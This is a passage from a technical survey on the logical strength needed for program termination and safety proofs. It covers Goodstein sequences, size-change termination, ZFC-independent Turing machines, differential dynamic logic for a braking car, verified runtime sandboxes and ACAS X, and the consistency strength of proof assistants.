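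The Ackermann function A is not primitive recursive. For every primitive recursive function f, there is an m such that f(n) < A(m, n) for all n. If A were primitive recursive, then the function that takes n to A(n, n) would be too, and some m would satisfy A(n, n) < A(m, n) for all n. Setting n = m gives A(m, m) < A(m, m), a contradiction. So IΣ1 cannot prove that the program computing A always halts. It can prove this for each fixed m, because A(m, n) is then a primitive recursive function of n.

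PA proves the general claim without mentioning ordinals. Let φ(m) be "for every n, the computation of A(m, n) finishes". φ(0) is immediate. Assuming φ(m), we prove φ(m + 1) by induction on n. The computation of A(m + 1, 0) finishes because that of A(m, 1) does. The computation of A(m + 1, n + 1) first needs A(m + 1, n), which finishes by the inner induction, and then applies A(m, ·) to the result, which finishes by φ(m). The outer induction is on φ, which has the Π2 form "for every n there is a finished computation". IΣ1 doesn't allow induction for such formulas. PA allows it for all formulas, but IΣ2, which allows one more quantifier than IΣ1, is enough.

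### Goodstein sequences

PA has a similar limit, at a much larger ordinal. A *Goodstein sequence* starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents, their exponents, and so on also written in base 2. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. Writing that term in base 3 in the same way, replacing every 3 with 4, and subtracting 1 gives the term after that, and the process continues until a term is 0. Starting from 4, the sequence begins as follows.

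| Number | Written in its base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers rise for an extremely long time, but the sequence reaches 0 after a number of steps that has over 121 million digits. Changing the base leaves the ordinal in the last column unchanged, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the sequence cannot go on forever. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

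Larger starting numbers have exponents within exponents, so their ordinals include ω^(ω^ω), ω^(ω^(ω^ω)) and so on, a series whose limit is the ordinal ε₀. For each ordinal below ε₀, PA proves that no sequence of the relevant kind can fall forever below it. PA can't prove this for ε₀ itself, because induction up to ε₀ yields the consistency of PA, as Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem either. For each individual starting number, PA does prove that the sequence ends, since this is a true Σ1 claim.

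A while-program that computes Goodstein sequences is short and contains no coded derivations, so it is a less contrived example than the search for a contradiction in PA. Goodstein's theorem is also one of the few theorems unprovable in PA that mathematicians found interesting in their own right. However, nobody has needed Goodstein sequences in control software.

ACL2, a theorem prover that chip makers have used to check arithmetic circuits, has induction up to ε₀ built in, so a verifier who wants it need not move to set theory. To define a recursive function, the user supplies a measure whose values are ordinals below ε₀, usually natural numbers, and ACL2 must prove that this measure decreases at each recursive call. The logic assumes that no sequence of these ordinals can decrease forever, so ACL2 can accept the Goodstein program as terminating.

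### Several measures instead of one

Inventing a measure is the difficult part of a termination proof, so much research has gone into avoiding it. In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko proved that one can use several simple measures together without specifying how to combine them. The program terminates if, for any two moments in a run, however far apart, at least one of the measures is lower at the later moment. The general theorem is about *well-founded relations*, which are relations without infinite descending sequences. A program terminates if and only if finitely many such relations together cover every pair of an earlier and a later state in a run.

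Steila and Yokoyama use this program as an example, where both variables change at once:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0 do
  if x > y then (x, y) := (y, 2^(x+y))
  else (x, y) := (x, y − 1)
```

The value of x never rises. If the first branch ran at least once between two moments, x is lower at the later one. Otherwise only the second branch ran, and y is lower. The measures x and y therefore suffice, and a tool can look for them separately. (The ordinal ω·x + y would also work, but then one has to know that x comes first.)

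Podelski and Rybalchenko's proof uses Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which states that if we colour all pairs from an infinite set with finitely many colours, there is an infinite subset whose pairs all have the same colour. If a run never ended, we could colour each pair of its moments by which of finitely many measures is lower at the later moment. By Ramsey's theorem, one of these measures would then fall forever along an infinite subset of the moments, which is impossible.

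*Reverse mathematics* is a way to measure the strength of the axioms behind this argument. One fixes a weak base theory and finds the principle that is equivalent to the theorem over it. The usual base theory, RCA₀, is about numbers and sets of numbers. It has Σ1 induction and proves, roughly, that all computable sets exist. It proves the same theorems about numbers alone as IΣ1.

Steila and Yokoyama found that for any fixed number k of relations, the termination theorem is equivalent over RCA₀ to a weak form of Ramsey's theorem with k colours. The weak form gives an infinite sequence in which all neighbouring pairs have the same colour, while pairs further apart may have any colour. The neighbouring pairs are enough, because a measure that falls from each moment in the sequence to the next falls forever. William Gasarch had asked for a natural example of a program whose termination proof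 by this method needs the full Ramsey's theorem. No such program exists, because the weak form is strictly weaker than the full theorem.

A limit on running time follows. If each step of the program is a primitive recursive function of the state, and each of the k relations has a primitive recursive bound on the length of its descending sequences, then the program's running time has a primitive recursive bound too. Steila and Yokoyama also give explicit figures using the functions

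F₀(x) = x + 1, and F_(n+1)(x) = the result of applying F_n to x, x + 1 times in a row.

F₁(x) is 2x + 1, F₂(x) is (x + 1)·2^(x+1) − 1, and every primitive recursive function eventually lies below some F_n. If F_h bounds all k relations and the growth of the state in one step, then F_(k+h+5) bounds the running time. In the example, with each state coded as a number, k = 2 and h = 2, so the bound is F₉. This is a huge overestimate, because the loop needs fewer than 2^(x+y+1) passes. In the other direction, if F_k bounds the running time of a program without choices or inputs, then k + 2 relations with the bound F₀ suffice, although they may not be computable.

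The method can't prove that the Ackermann program terminates as long as the relations have primitive recursive bounds. It still can't if one starts from linear bounds and uses the theorem a fixed number of times to show that the relations themselves are well-founded.

Justifying a tool that applies the method to any program takes stronger axioms than justifying one application. RCA₀ proves the theorem for each fixed k when the measures take natural-number values. It doesn't prove the theorem for all k at once, which Steila and Yokoyama showed is equivalent to the claim that every F_k is total, including when the definition starts from an arbitrary function instead of x + 1.

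### Size-change termination

Another method, *size-change termination*, does prove automatically that the Ackermann function terminates. Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced it for programs made of recursive functions. For each call, a tool draws a small graph showing which arguments certainly fall and which certainly don't rise. The program terminates if every infinite sequence of calls would make some value fall infinitely often.

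Brotherston and colleagues use a related condition in Hoare logic. Their cyclic proofs replace the loop rule with one that unrolls a single pass, and the proof may return to an earlier claim. For total correctness, every infinite path through the proof must contain a value that decreases infinitely often.

The Ackermann function needs two graphs:

- In the calls A(m − 1, 1) and A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)), m falls. Nothing is recorded about n.
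- In the inner call A(m, n − 1), m does not rise and n falls.

An infinite sequence of calls would either keep returning to the graph in which m falls, or eventually use only the graph in which n falls. Neither is possible, because a natural number cannot keep falling forever. To decide the question in general, the tool joins graphs end to end until no new ones appear. It then checks that every graph that yields itself when joined to itself has some argument that falls compared with its own earlier value. There are only finitely many graphs, so the check always finishes. For the Ackermann function, joining the two graphs creates no new ones, and both pass.

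The original proof that this finite check agrees with the condition on infinite sequences used Ramsey's theorem for pairs. In *The strength of the SCT criterion*, Frittaion, Steila and Yokoyama (2017) showed that over RCA₀ the theorem is equivalent to Σ2 induction, which is also enough to prove that the Ackermann function is total.

That theorem is only about graphs, so one still has to prove that programs which pass the check terminate. In *The strength of SCT soundness*, Frittaion, Pelupessy and colleagues (2017) proved that this claim is equivalent over RCA₀ to the principle that ω^(ω^ω) has no infinite descending sequence. The usual proof requires ACA₀, a stronger theory with the same theorems about numbers as PA. The corresponding principle for ω^ω is equivalent to the totality of the Ackermann function, again in a version that may start from an arbitrary function. The principle for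 ω^(ω^ω) is equivalent to the totality of all generalisations of that function to more arguments.

Functions of that kind also bound the running time of programs that pass the check, if their basic operations are simple. But if every recursive call is the last thing its function does, as when a programmer rewrites a loop as a recursion, the bound is primitive recursive. The check therefore accepts Ackermann's three equations but must reject the program with the stack, because its running time exceeds that bound. Whether a program passes depends on how the programmer wrote the function as well as on what it computes.

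Since ω^(ω^ω) is far below ε₀, PA is strong enough for both methods.

### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

A *Turing machine* is a minimal computer with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols, here 0 and 1, on an unlimited tape. For some of these machines, ZFC cannot settle whether they halt on a blank tape. One such machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC, as the sabotaged tank controller does.

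Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson asked in 2016 how small such a machine can be, and built one with 7,910 states. The number of states seems to be a proper measure of complexity when the machine starts on a blank tape, as Aaronson argued in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. A small *universal* machine doesn't answer the question, because the program on its tape can contain the complexity.

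Others have since reduced the number of states. Stefan O'Rear reached 1,919 in the same month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. The current smallest machine listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026 and formalised the result with the AI system Claude. The entry links to a file for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The original machine relied on a theorem of Harvey Friedman for which no proof has been published. The later machines search directly for a contradiction in set theory, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove that they run forever if it is consistent. If ZFC is also sound, it cannot prove that they halt either.

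Briggs, Deka and colleagues (2025) settled which five-state Turing machines halt, using a Coq proof that enumerates 181,385,789 machines and decides each one. The longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the whole proof can be formalised in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The smallest machine whose halting ZFC cannot decide therefore has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough for a machine that ZFC cannot decide, and 10 for one that PA cannot.

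### Loops with a fixed limit

Flight and car software contains far more code than a machine with 215 states, so it is large enough to have this problem. Its programmers avoid it by restricting loops and recursion. Gerard Holzmann's ten rules for safety-critical code, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2006, ban recursion and require every loop to have a fixed limit on its iterations that a tool can easily confirm. The MISRA guidelines for C, which originated in the car industry, also advise against recursion.

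An engineer has to show that a cycle finishes in, say, ten milliseconds, so a proof that it finishes eventually isn't enough. The waiting loop with uncapped replies always terminates, but it can't be guaranteed to meet any deadline. With at most 3 queries and replies capped at 50 ticks, it takes at most 153 passes. The engineer still has to know how long a pass takes on the actual processor, and stronger axioms don't help with that.

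A fixed limit also makes the termination proof trivial. If a counter i starts at 0, rises by one in each pass and stops the loop at 153, the measure is 153 − i. Proving that it falls takes only addition and comparison, so Presburger arithmetic is enough.

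## Real numbers and differential equations in the model of the plant

The tank was easy to describe because its level is a whole number that changes once per cycle. A car's position and speed change continuously, even between its controller's decisions. Proving that the car stops in time requires a theory of real numbers and motion as well as a theory of programs. Engineers use the term *hybrid system* for a system that combines program steps with continuous change.

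André Platzer's *differential dynamic logic* (dL) extends Hoare's approach to systems modelled with differential equations. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) surveys dL and its variants for distributed systems and systems with random behaviour.

### Programs that contain differential equations

In dL, one language describes both the controller and the plant. Its *hybrid programs* have these parts:

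| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := θ | sets x to the value of θ |
| x := * | sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | continues if Q holds, and otherwise discards the run |
| α; β | runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = θ & Q} | lets x change at the rate θ for any length of time during which Q stays true |

The formula [α]φ, with the *box modality*, holds in a state if φ holds after every run of α from that state. So φ → [α]ψ has the same meaning as the Hoare triple {φ} α {ψ}. The formula ⟨α⟩φ, with the *diamond modality*, holds in a state if φ holds after at least one run of α from that state.

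A differential equation may run for any length of time that Q allows, so a box formula also covers the moments between two decisions. Since α* may stop after any number of repetitions, the postcondition isn't vacuous, whereas it was for the tank's endless loop "while true do C".

### A car that must stop in time

A car at position x drives with speed v towards a point m that it must not pass. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at A and braking at b, where A, b and ε are positive constants. In dL, with G for the condition under which the controller may accelerate, this becomes:

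```
ctrl  =  (?G; a := A) ∪ (a := −b)
plant =  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}
```

The clock t limits the time until the next decision, and v ≥ 0 prevents a braking car from reversing. The safety claim is

v ≥ 0 ∧ I → [(ctrl; plant)*] x ≤ m,

where I is the loop invariant. To find I, suppose the car brakes from now on. It stops after v/b seconds and v²/(2b) metres, and this distance must fit between x and m. That gives

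I: v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

Since v² is never negative, I implies x ≤ m.

The controller may accelerate only if I will still hold at the next decision. After ε seconds of acceleration the speed is v + Aε and the position is x + vε + Aε²/2, so the requirement is

(v + Aε)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vε − Aε²/2).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms yields

G: 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

With b = 5, A = 2, ε = 0.1 and v = 20, in metres and seconds, the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to brake. If it first accelerates for a tenth of a second, it needs 428.14/10, or about 42.8 metres, because it travels 2.01 metres while accelerating and its higher speed of 20.2 metres per second adds 0.8 metres to the braking distance.

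### Proofs without solving the equation

The calculation of G used the solution of the car's differential equation, a polynomial in time. Many plants have solutions with sines and exponentials, or no closed-form solution at all. A *differential invariant* can be proved without solving the equation. To show that p ≤ q stays true, it is enough to show that p ≤ q at the start and that p never grows faster than q. One computes both rates by the ordinary rules of differentiation, then replaces the derivatives of the variables with the right-hand sides of the differential equation.

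While the car brakes, v² changes at the rate 2v·(−b) = −2bv, and 2b(m − x) changes at the same rate. So I stays true. While the car accelerates, v² rises and 2b(m − x) falls, so one needs a stronger condition. Replacing ε in G with the remaining time ε − t gives

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(A(ε − t)² + 2(ε − t)v).

The condition holds at t = 0 because the controller has just tested G, and it continues to hold throughout the acceleration because both sides again change at the rate −2bv. The last term is never negative, so the condition implies that I also holds throughout.

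Comparing rates cannot prove every condition that stays true. Suppose a car coasts with v′ = −v, so that drag slows it in proportion to its speed. If v > 0 at the start, v approaches zero but never reaches it. Comparing rates cannot prove this, because v decreases while 0 stays constant. Adding a *differential ghost*, a variable that exists only in the proof, solves the problem. Here the ghost is y, with y′ = y/2. The product vy² changes at the rate −vy² + 2vy·(y/2) = 0, so if y starts at 1/√v, then vy² always equals 1 and v must be positive.

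The ghost must have a solution for as long as the original system runs. A ghost with y′ = y² and a positive initial value grows to infinity in finite time, and the proof would then not cover the car's motion after that time.

### Which questions about real numbers a computer can decide

What remains of the car proof is a list of implications between polynomial inequalities, such as "I implies x ≤ m". They multiply variables, so Presburger arithmetic cannot express them. No algorithm decides all sentences of this kind about whole numbers, but Tarski's algorithm does for the reals. It works by *quantifier elimination*, which turns a formula with "for all" and "there is" into an equivalent one without them. For a car with v ≥ 0 and b > 0, for instance,

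∀t (t ≥ 0 → x + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m) is equivalent to v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

Quantifier elimination can thus find the car's invariant. If a sentence has no free variables, elimination leaves only a statement about particular numbers, which a computer can evaluate.

The difficulty is the running time. According to *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025), no finite tower of exponents bounds it for Tarski's original algorithm. In 1975 George Collins proposed *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, whose running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. It divides space into cells in which no constraint changes its truth value, and tests one point per cell. For the single constraint t² < 2, the five cells are the two roots of t² = 2 and the three intervals around them. SMT solvers are automatic provers for formulas that combine logic with arithmetic, and *A Survey on the Use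 of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) describes the method's integration into them as a key development of the last decade.

This theory handles real numbers but is weak in consistency strength, since PRA proves it consistent. It is decidable only because its formulas cannot define the set of integers. Adding a symbol for "x is an integer" lets the language express every sentence of PA, and therefore the halting problem. Adding the sine function has the same effect, because x is an integer exactly when sin(πx) = 0, and π can be defined as the only zero of sine between 3 and 4.

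Sine and cosine appear in a plant model as soon as something rotates, because they solve the equations x′ = y, y′ = −x. A proof can often avoid them by using differential invariants. In this example, x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the point stays on its circle, and the proof uses only polynomials. For problems where the proof can't avoid such functions, *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) develops axioms that determine them up to a numerical approximation.

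### The axioms behind the existence of solutions

A box formula about a differential equation is true when a property holds along every solution. If the equation had no solution, the plant in the model could never move, and an engineer could learn nothing from the safety proof. We therefore also want to prove that solutions exist, and reverse mathematics can determine which axioms that proof needs.

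The Cauchy–Peano theorem states that an equation y′ = f(t, y) with f continuous has a solution for at least a short time. Simpson (1984), in *Which set existence axioms are needed to prove the Cauchy/Peano theorem*, proved that over RCA₀ the theorem is equivalent to *weak König's lemma*, the principle that every infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. RCA₀ alone does not prove the theorem, because it guarantees roughly only computable objects, and in 1979 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published a computable differential equation without a computable solution.

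The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If y′ = 2√|y| and y starts at 0, then y can stay at 0 forever, follow t², or stay at 0 until any chosen time and then rise. A safety engineer would want the largest solution, as the worst case. William Osgood proved that a largest solution exists, and Simpson showed that Osgood's theorem is equivalent to *arithmetical comprehension*, the main axiom of ACA₀, which is as strong as PA.

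A *Lipschitz condition* limits how fast f can change as y changes, and it makes the solution unique. One can then construct the solution in RCA₀ by successive approximations. This covers dL's differential equations, because their right-hand sides are polynomials, which satisfy the condition on every bounded region. Even weak König's lemma would add little strength, because adding it to RCA₀ yields no new theorems about the natural numbers alone.

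### Platzer's completeness theorems

dL as a whole is undecidable even though its arithmetic is decidable, because loops bring back the whole numbers. The formula

⟨n := 0; (n := n + 1)*⟩ n = x

holds exactly when x is a natural number. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no axioms that a computer can list will prove every valid formula of dL. Platzer instead proved relative completeness, as Cook had for while-programs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives two versions:

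- Every valid dL formula follows by dL's axioms and rules from valid formulas about differential equations.
- Every valid dL formula follows by the same axioms and rules from valid formulas about discrete programs.

The proof for differential equations codes several real numbers as one by interleaving their digits, much as Gödel coded a series of whole numbers as one. The proof for discrete programs replaces each differential equation with many short straight steps and relies on what happens as the steps shrink. In principle, then, a way to settle every question about programs with real variables would also settle every question about dL models of cars and aircraft, without any further axioms about motion.

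There is also a completeness result that needs no such assumption. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) recalls that if a condition in polynomial arithmetic is an invariant of a differential equation, this can be proved in dL, and a computer can find the proof. A computer can also refute a false candidate. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the safety proof of a true claim can then fail, in theory, only if the invariants it requires can be expressed in dL but not in real arithmetic. The invariants for the car can be expressed in real arithmetic.

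Liveness proofs have less support. The theorem prover for dL, KeYmaera X, handles box formulas well but diamond formulas poorly, so *RDFdL* (2026) rewrites the claim that a certain trajectory exists as a box formula. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) instead restricts the claims to a fragment of dL whose true formulas remain true under infinitesimal disturbances. This makes completeness possible for reachability claims, because a simulation with small enough error bounds will eventually confirm every true one. Reachability claims in this fragment resemble the Σ1 claims of arithmetic in this respect.

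### From the model to machine code

A proof about the car in dL concerns exact real numbers and a controller that may choose freely between options, but the processor runs a fixed program on numbers with 32 or 64 bits. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) connects the two with an automatic chain of proofs. Its main example is a robot at distance d from an obstacle. The robot can set its speed v instantly to anything up to V, and may drive on only if d ≥ εV. The proof uses the invariant d ≥ v(ε − t), which resembles the car's.

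The chain starts with a safety proof in KeYmaera X. A component called ModelPlex uses this proof to generate a *sandbox*, a program that wraps around an unverified controller, which could even be a neural network. In each cycle, the sandbox gets a speed from the controller and checks whether the verified model allows it. If not, the sandbox stops the robot. It then reads the sensors and checks whether the robot moved as the plant model permits. If this second check fails, the sandbox raises an alarm, and the proof guarantees nothing from then on because the physical assumptions no longer hold.

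The sandbox represents each real number by an interval between two 32-bit integers. The result of comparing two intervals is true, false or unknown. For example, if one value lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 3, either could be larger, so the result is unknown. The sandbox treats "unknown" as a failed check. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the result is "true" or "false", it is correct for the exact real numbers.

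They also wrote a second checker for KeYmaera X's proofs and verified it in Isabelle/HOL. The sandbox proofs have around 200,000 steps, which would take days to check inside Isabelle/HOL, so they translated the checker by hand into HOL4 and compiled it. The compiled checker rechecked the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. Provided the arithmetic is right, the model's safety could now be wrongly accepted only if the kernels of KeYmaera X and Isabelle/HOL both failed.

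| What the link establishes | Logic and tool | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the sandbox are safe. | dL in KeYmaera X | the solver for real arithmetic |
| The dL proof is valid. | HOL in Isabelle/HOL | the Isabelle/HOL kernel, the hand-written proof parser, the hand translation into HOL4 |
| Safety survives the change to 32-bit intervals. | HOL in Isabelle/HOL | the Isabelle/HOL kernel, the accuracy of the sensors |
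| A program in the language CakeML carries out the sandbox. | HOL in HOL4 | the HOL4 kernel, the translated definitions, the code for sensors and motors, the protection of the sandbox's memory from the outside controller |
| The machine code behaves like the CakeML program. | HOL in HOL4 | the CakeML compiler's assumptions about the processor |

The two HOL kernels together have about 12,000 lines. The arithmetic solver has to be trusted separately, because the theorem about the proof checker assumes that every arithmetic fact in the proof is true. These facts are decidable, but Bohrer and colleagues found that checking them with verified methods took too much computation. Solvers that output proofs exist and would fit into the chain, but how to make them work on large problems was an open question.

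Such a solver can output an expression that proves its answer, so it doesn't have to justify its whole search. For "I implies x ≤ m", the expression can be v² + 2b(x − m), which is at most 0 by I. If x were greater than m, the expression would be the sum of a square and a positive number, and so greater than 0, which is a contradiction. Finding a suitable expression can be hard, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. In practice, engineers still rely on outside solvers. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies KeYmaera X to a controller from Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, and uses the commercial Wolfram Engine for quantifier elimination.

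The machine-code theorem also allows the program to run out of memory and exit, and no proof establishes that a cycle takes at most ε seconds. A late cycle still triggers the alarm, because the sensor check includes the clock.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the sandbox on a small robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and cycles of 180 to 220 milliseconds. One of the outside controllers was written to jump to top speed near the obstacle. The sandbox took over when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that the group later replaced the foundation of the chain with constructive hybrid games, which cover more kinds of models.

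### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots of other aircraft. The system is meant to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It looks up the advice in a large table, which its designers computed by optimising over the probable movements of two aircraft. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers to check the system, and describe this work in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015).

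No system can prevent every near collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to manoeuvre. The table is also too large to put into a dL model. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a near collision. In their dL model, the system may keep its current advisory or switch, any number of times, to another whose safe region contains the aircraft's current positions and speeds. The pilot may use any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory. The researchers proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that no near collision occurs in this model.

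The proof describes a safe region with three "for all" quantifiers, over time and the aircraft's future positions. Checking billions of table entries requires a formula without quantifiers. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, report that quantifier elimination could in theory produce this formula but would not finish in reasonable time. They constructed it by hand from the geometry and proved the two descriptions equivalent. Their first attempt, to prove safety directly from the quantifier-free formula, had been much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) demonstrates on this case a method for transferring a finished safety proof from one description to the other.

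Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 points for which the table stores scores. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory violated the safety condition while another advisory satisfied it. Assuming that the pilot reacts after three seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the points. The table is not provably safe at every one of the remaining points, because they include some where no advisory satisfies the condition.

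In one counterexample, the two aircraft approach head-on from 4,000 feet apart, closing at 180 feet per second. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descends at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If neither changed its vertical speed, they would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still well apart horizontally. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the other aircraft keeps descending, and after about 22 seconds they pass 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

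Most of the counterexamples are less serious, because the model assumed that the pilot follows an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can correct it later. Jeannin and colleagues proved a second safety theorem, for advisories that a later one can still make safe. They repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The stricter condition gave about 15 billion counterexamples each time, and allowing for later corrections left between 32 million and 899 million. Even these may not all be dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

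The safety theorems cover every real-valued position and speed in the model, but the comparison covers only the stored points. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between them, and the advisory inside a cell can differ from those at all its corners. The model also assumes that both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, that the other aircraft doesn't react, and that the sensors are exact. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) moved the verification to differential game logic, which extends dL to hybrid systems in which two players make opposing choices.

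## The logics of proof assistants, and how much of their strength is used

The robot's chain of proofs ended in Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, two proof assistants with nearly the same logic. The designers of a proof assistant choose one logic for all its users, so the kernel checks five linear inequalities about a tank in the same logic as a theorem about infinite cardinals. The table lists the main proof assistants from the weakest logic to the strongest.

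| Proof assistant | Logic | Place on the ladder | What people have verified with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2 | recursive functions, with induction up to ε₀ | just above PA | floating-point division on AMD's K5 processor |
| HOL4, HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | higher-order logic | between second-order arithmetic and ZFC | the CakeML compiler (HOL4), the seL4 operating-system kernel (Isabelle/HOL) |
| Atelier B, for the B method | typed set theory | about level with HOL | the control software of Paris Métro line 14 |
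| Rocq | calculus of inductive constructions | with excluded middle and choice, ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals for every n | the CompCert C compiler |
| Lean | a variant of Rocq's calculus, with choice | the same | a model of Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions |
| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck set theory | ZFC with inaccessible cardinals above every set | mainly pure mathematics |

The order agrees with an informal ranking that Mario Carneiro, who studies Lean's theory, gave in reply to Lau's (2020) question, *Consistency strength of different theorem provers*. He added that it is still "morally correct" to treat the systems as equivalent, because most people don't take advantage of the differences.

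### ACL2, HOL and the B method

ACL2's formulas are about recursive functions on numbers, strings and lists. ACL2 is stronger than PA because it has induction up to ε₀, which Gentzen used to prove PA consistent. Second-order arithmetic is stronger than ACL2 because it can code all of ACL2's objects as natural numbers, define truth for sentences about them, and so prove ACL2 consistent.

HOL is based on a type theory Alonzo Church published in 1940. It starts with a type of two truth values and an infinite type, and for any types A and B it has the type A → B of functions from A to B. A set of numbers is a function from numbers to truth values, and a set of such sets is a function from those functions to truth values. The standard model interprets the infinite type as the natural numbers and A → B as the set of all functions from A to B. Each new arrow moves up only finitely many levels in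 the hierarchy of sets, so every type fits below level ω + ω. ZFC proves that this level exists, and hence that HOL is consistent. HOL can't prove its own consistency this way, because it has no counterpart to ZFC's *axiom of replacement*, which collects the results of applying a rule to all elements of a set.

Isabelle/HOL allows a wider range of definitions than plain HOL. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu proved in 2018 that these definitions yield no new theorems in the original language. The seL4 proof, finished in 2009, uses some 200,000 lines of Isabelle to verify about 8,700 lines of C.

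In the B method, engineers start from an abstract machine with an invariant and refine it into code, proving at each step that the new version respects the old one. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who developed the method, gave it a set theory in which every set has a type built from basic sets by pairing and power sets. Like HOL's types, these sets all lie in the levels below ω + ω, and the theory has no replacement axiom, so it is about as strong as HOL. The trains on Paris Métro line 14 have run without drivers since 1998 on software developed this way. The proof consists of 27,800 lemmas, and tools proved about 92 per cent of them automatically.

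### Universes, impredicativity and choice

Rocq and Lean use a richer type theory, the calculus of inductive constructions. Its types can depend on values, as in "lists of length n". A proposition is a type whose members are its proofs, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type. Most of the theory's strength comes from universes, an impredicative type of propositions, and choice.

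A *universe* is a type whose members are types. The lowest, Type₀, contains the type of natural numbers and, for any two types it contains, the type of functions between them. Type₀ belongs to Type₁, Type₁ to Type₂, and so on. Werner interpreted each universe as a level of the set-theoretic hierarchy in *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997). If such a level contains A and contains B(a) for every a in A, it must also contain the set of all functions that pick an element of B(a) for each a. Levels that end at an inaccessible cardinal have this property. Werner needed n − 1 inaccessible cardinals to interpret the theory with n universes.

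Universes alone produce little strength. Per Martin-Löf's type theory has them too, but participants in a discussion started by Hanson (2025), *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*, place it well below second-order arithmetic. Martin-Löf's theory lacks Prop, the type of propositions in Rocq and Lean. Prop is *impredicative*, which means a statement about all propositions, or about all members of any universe, is itself a member of Prop. A definition can therefore refer to a collection that includes the thing it defines.

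Werner's representation of sets in type theory, which follows Peter Aczel's, shows what Prop contributes. A set is a tree, consisting of a type A from Type₀ and a function that assigns a smaller tree to each member of A. These smaller trees are the elements of the set. The empty set uses a type with no members, and a set with two elements can use a type with two. The power set of a set built on A uses the type A → Prop, which belongs to Type₀ only because Prop is impredicative.

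Replacement is harder to obtain. Suppose that for each x in a set s there is exactly one y that stands in some relation to x. Building the set of all these y requires a function that takes each x to its y. A proof in Prop that y exists does not supply this function, because the theory generally forbids programs from extracting data from proofs. An axiom of choice does supply it, and with that axiom the theory with n + 2 universes can represent ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Together, Werner's two constructions show that the type theory gains strength from added universes at the same rate as ZFC does from added inaccessible cardinals.

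Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proved that in Lean's type theory with two universes and no choice axiom, the principle of excluded middle (every proposition is true or false) is enough to imply that ZF is consistent. Without choice, the theory had seemed likely to be far weaker than ZF. The description of the Rocq package *coq-zfc*, which contains Werner's construction, calls a choice axiom necessary for replacement.

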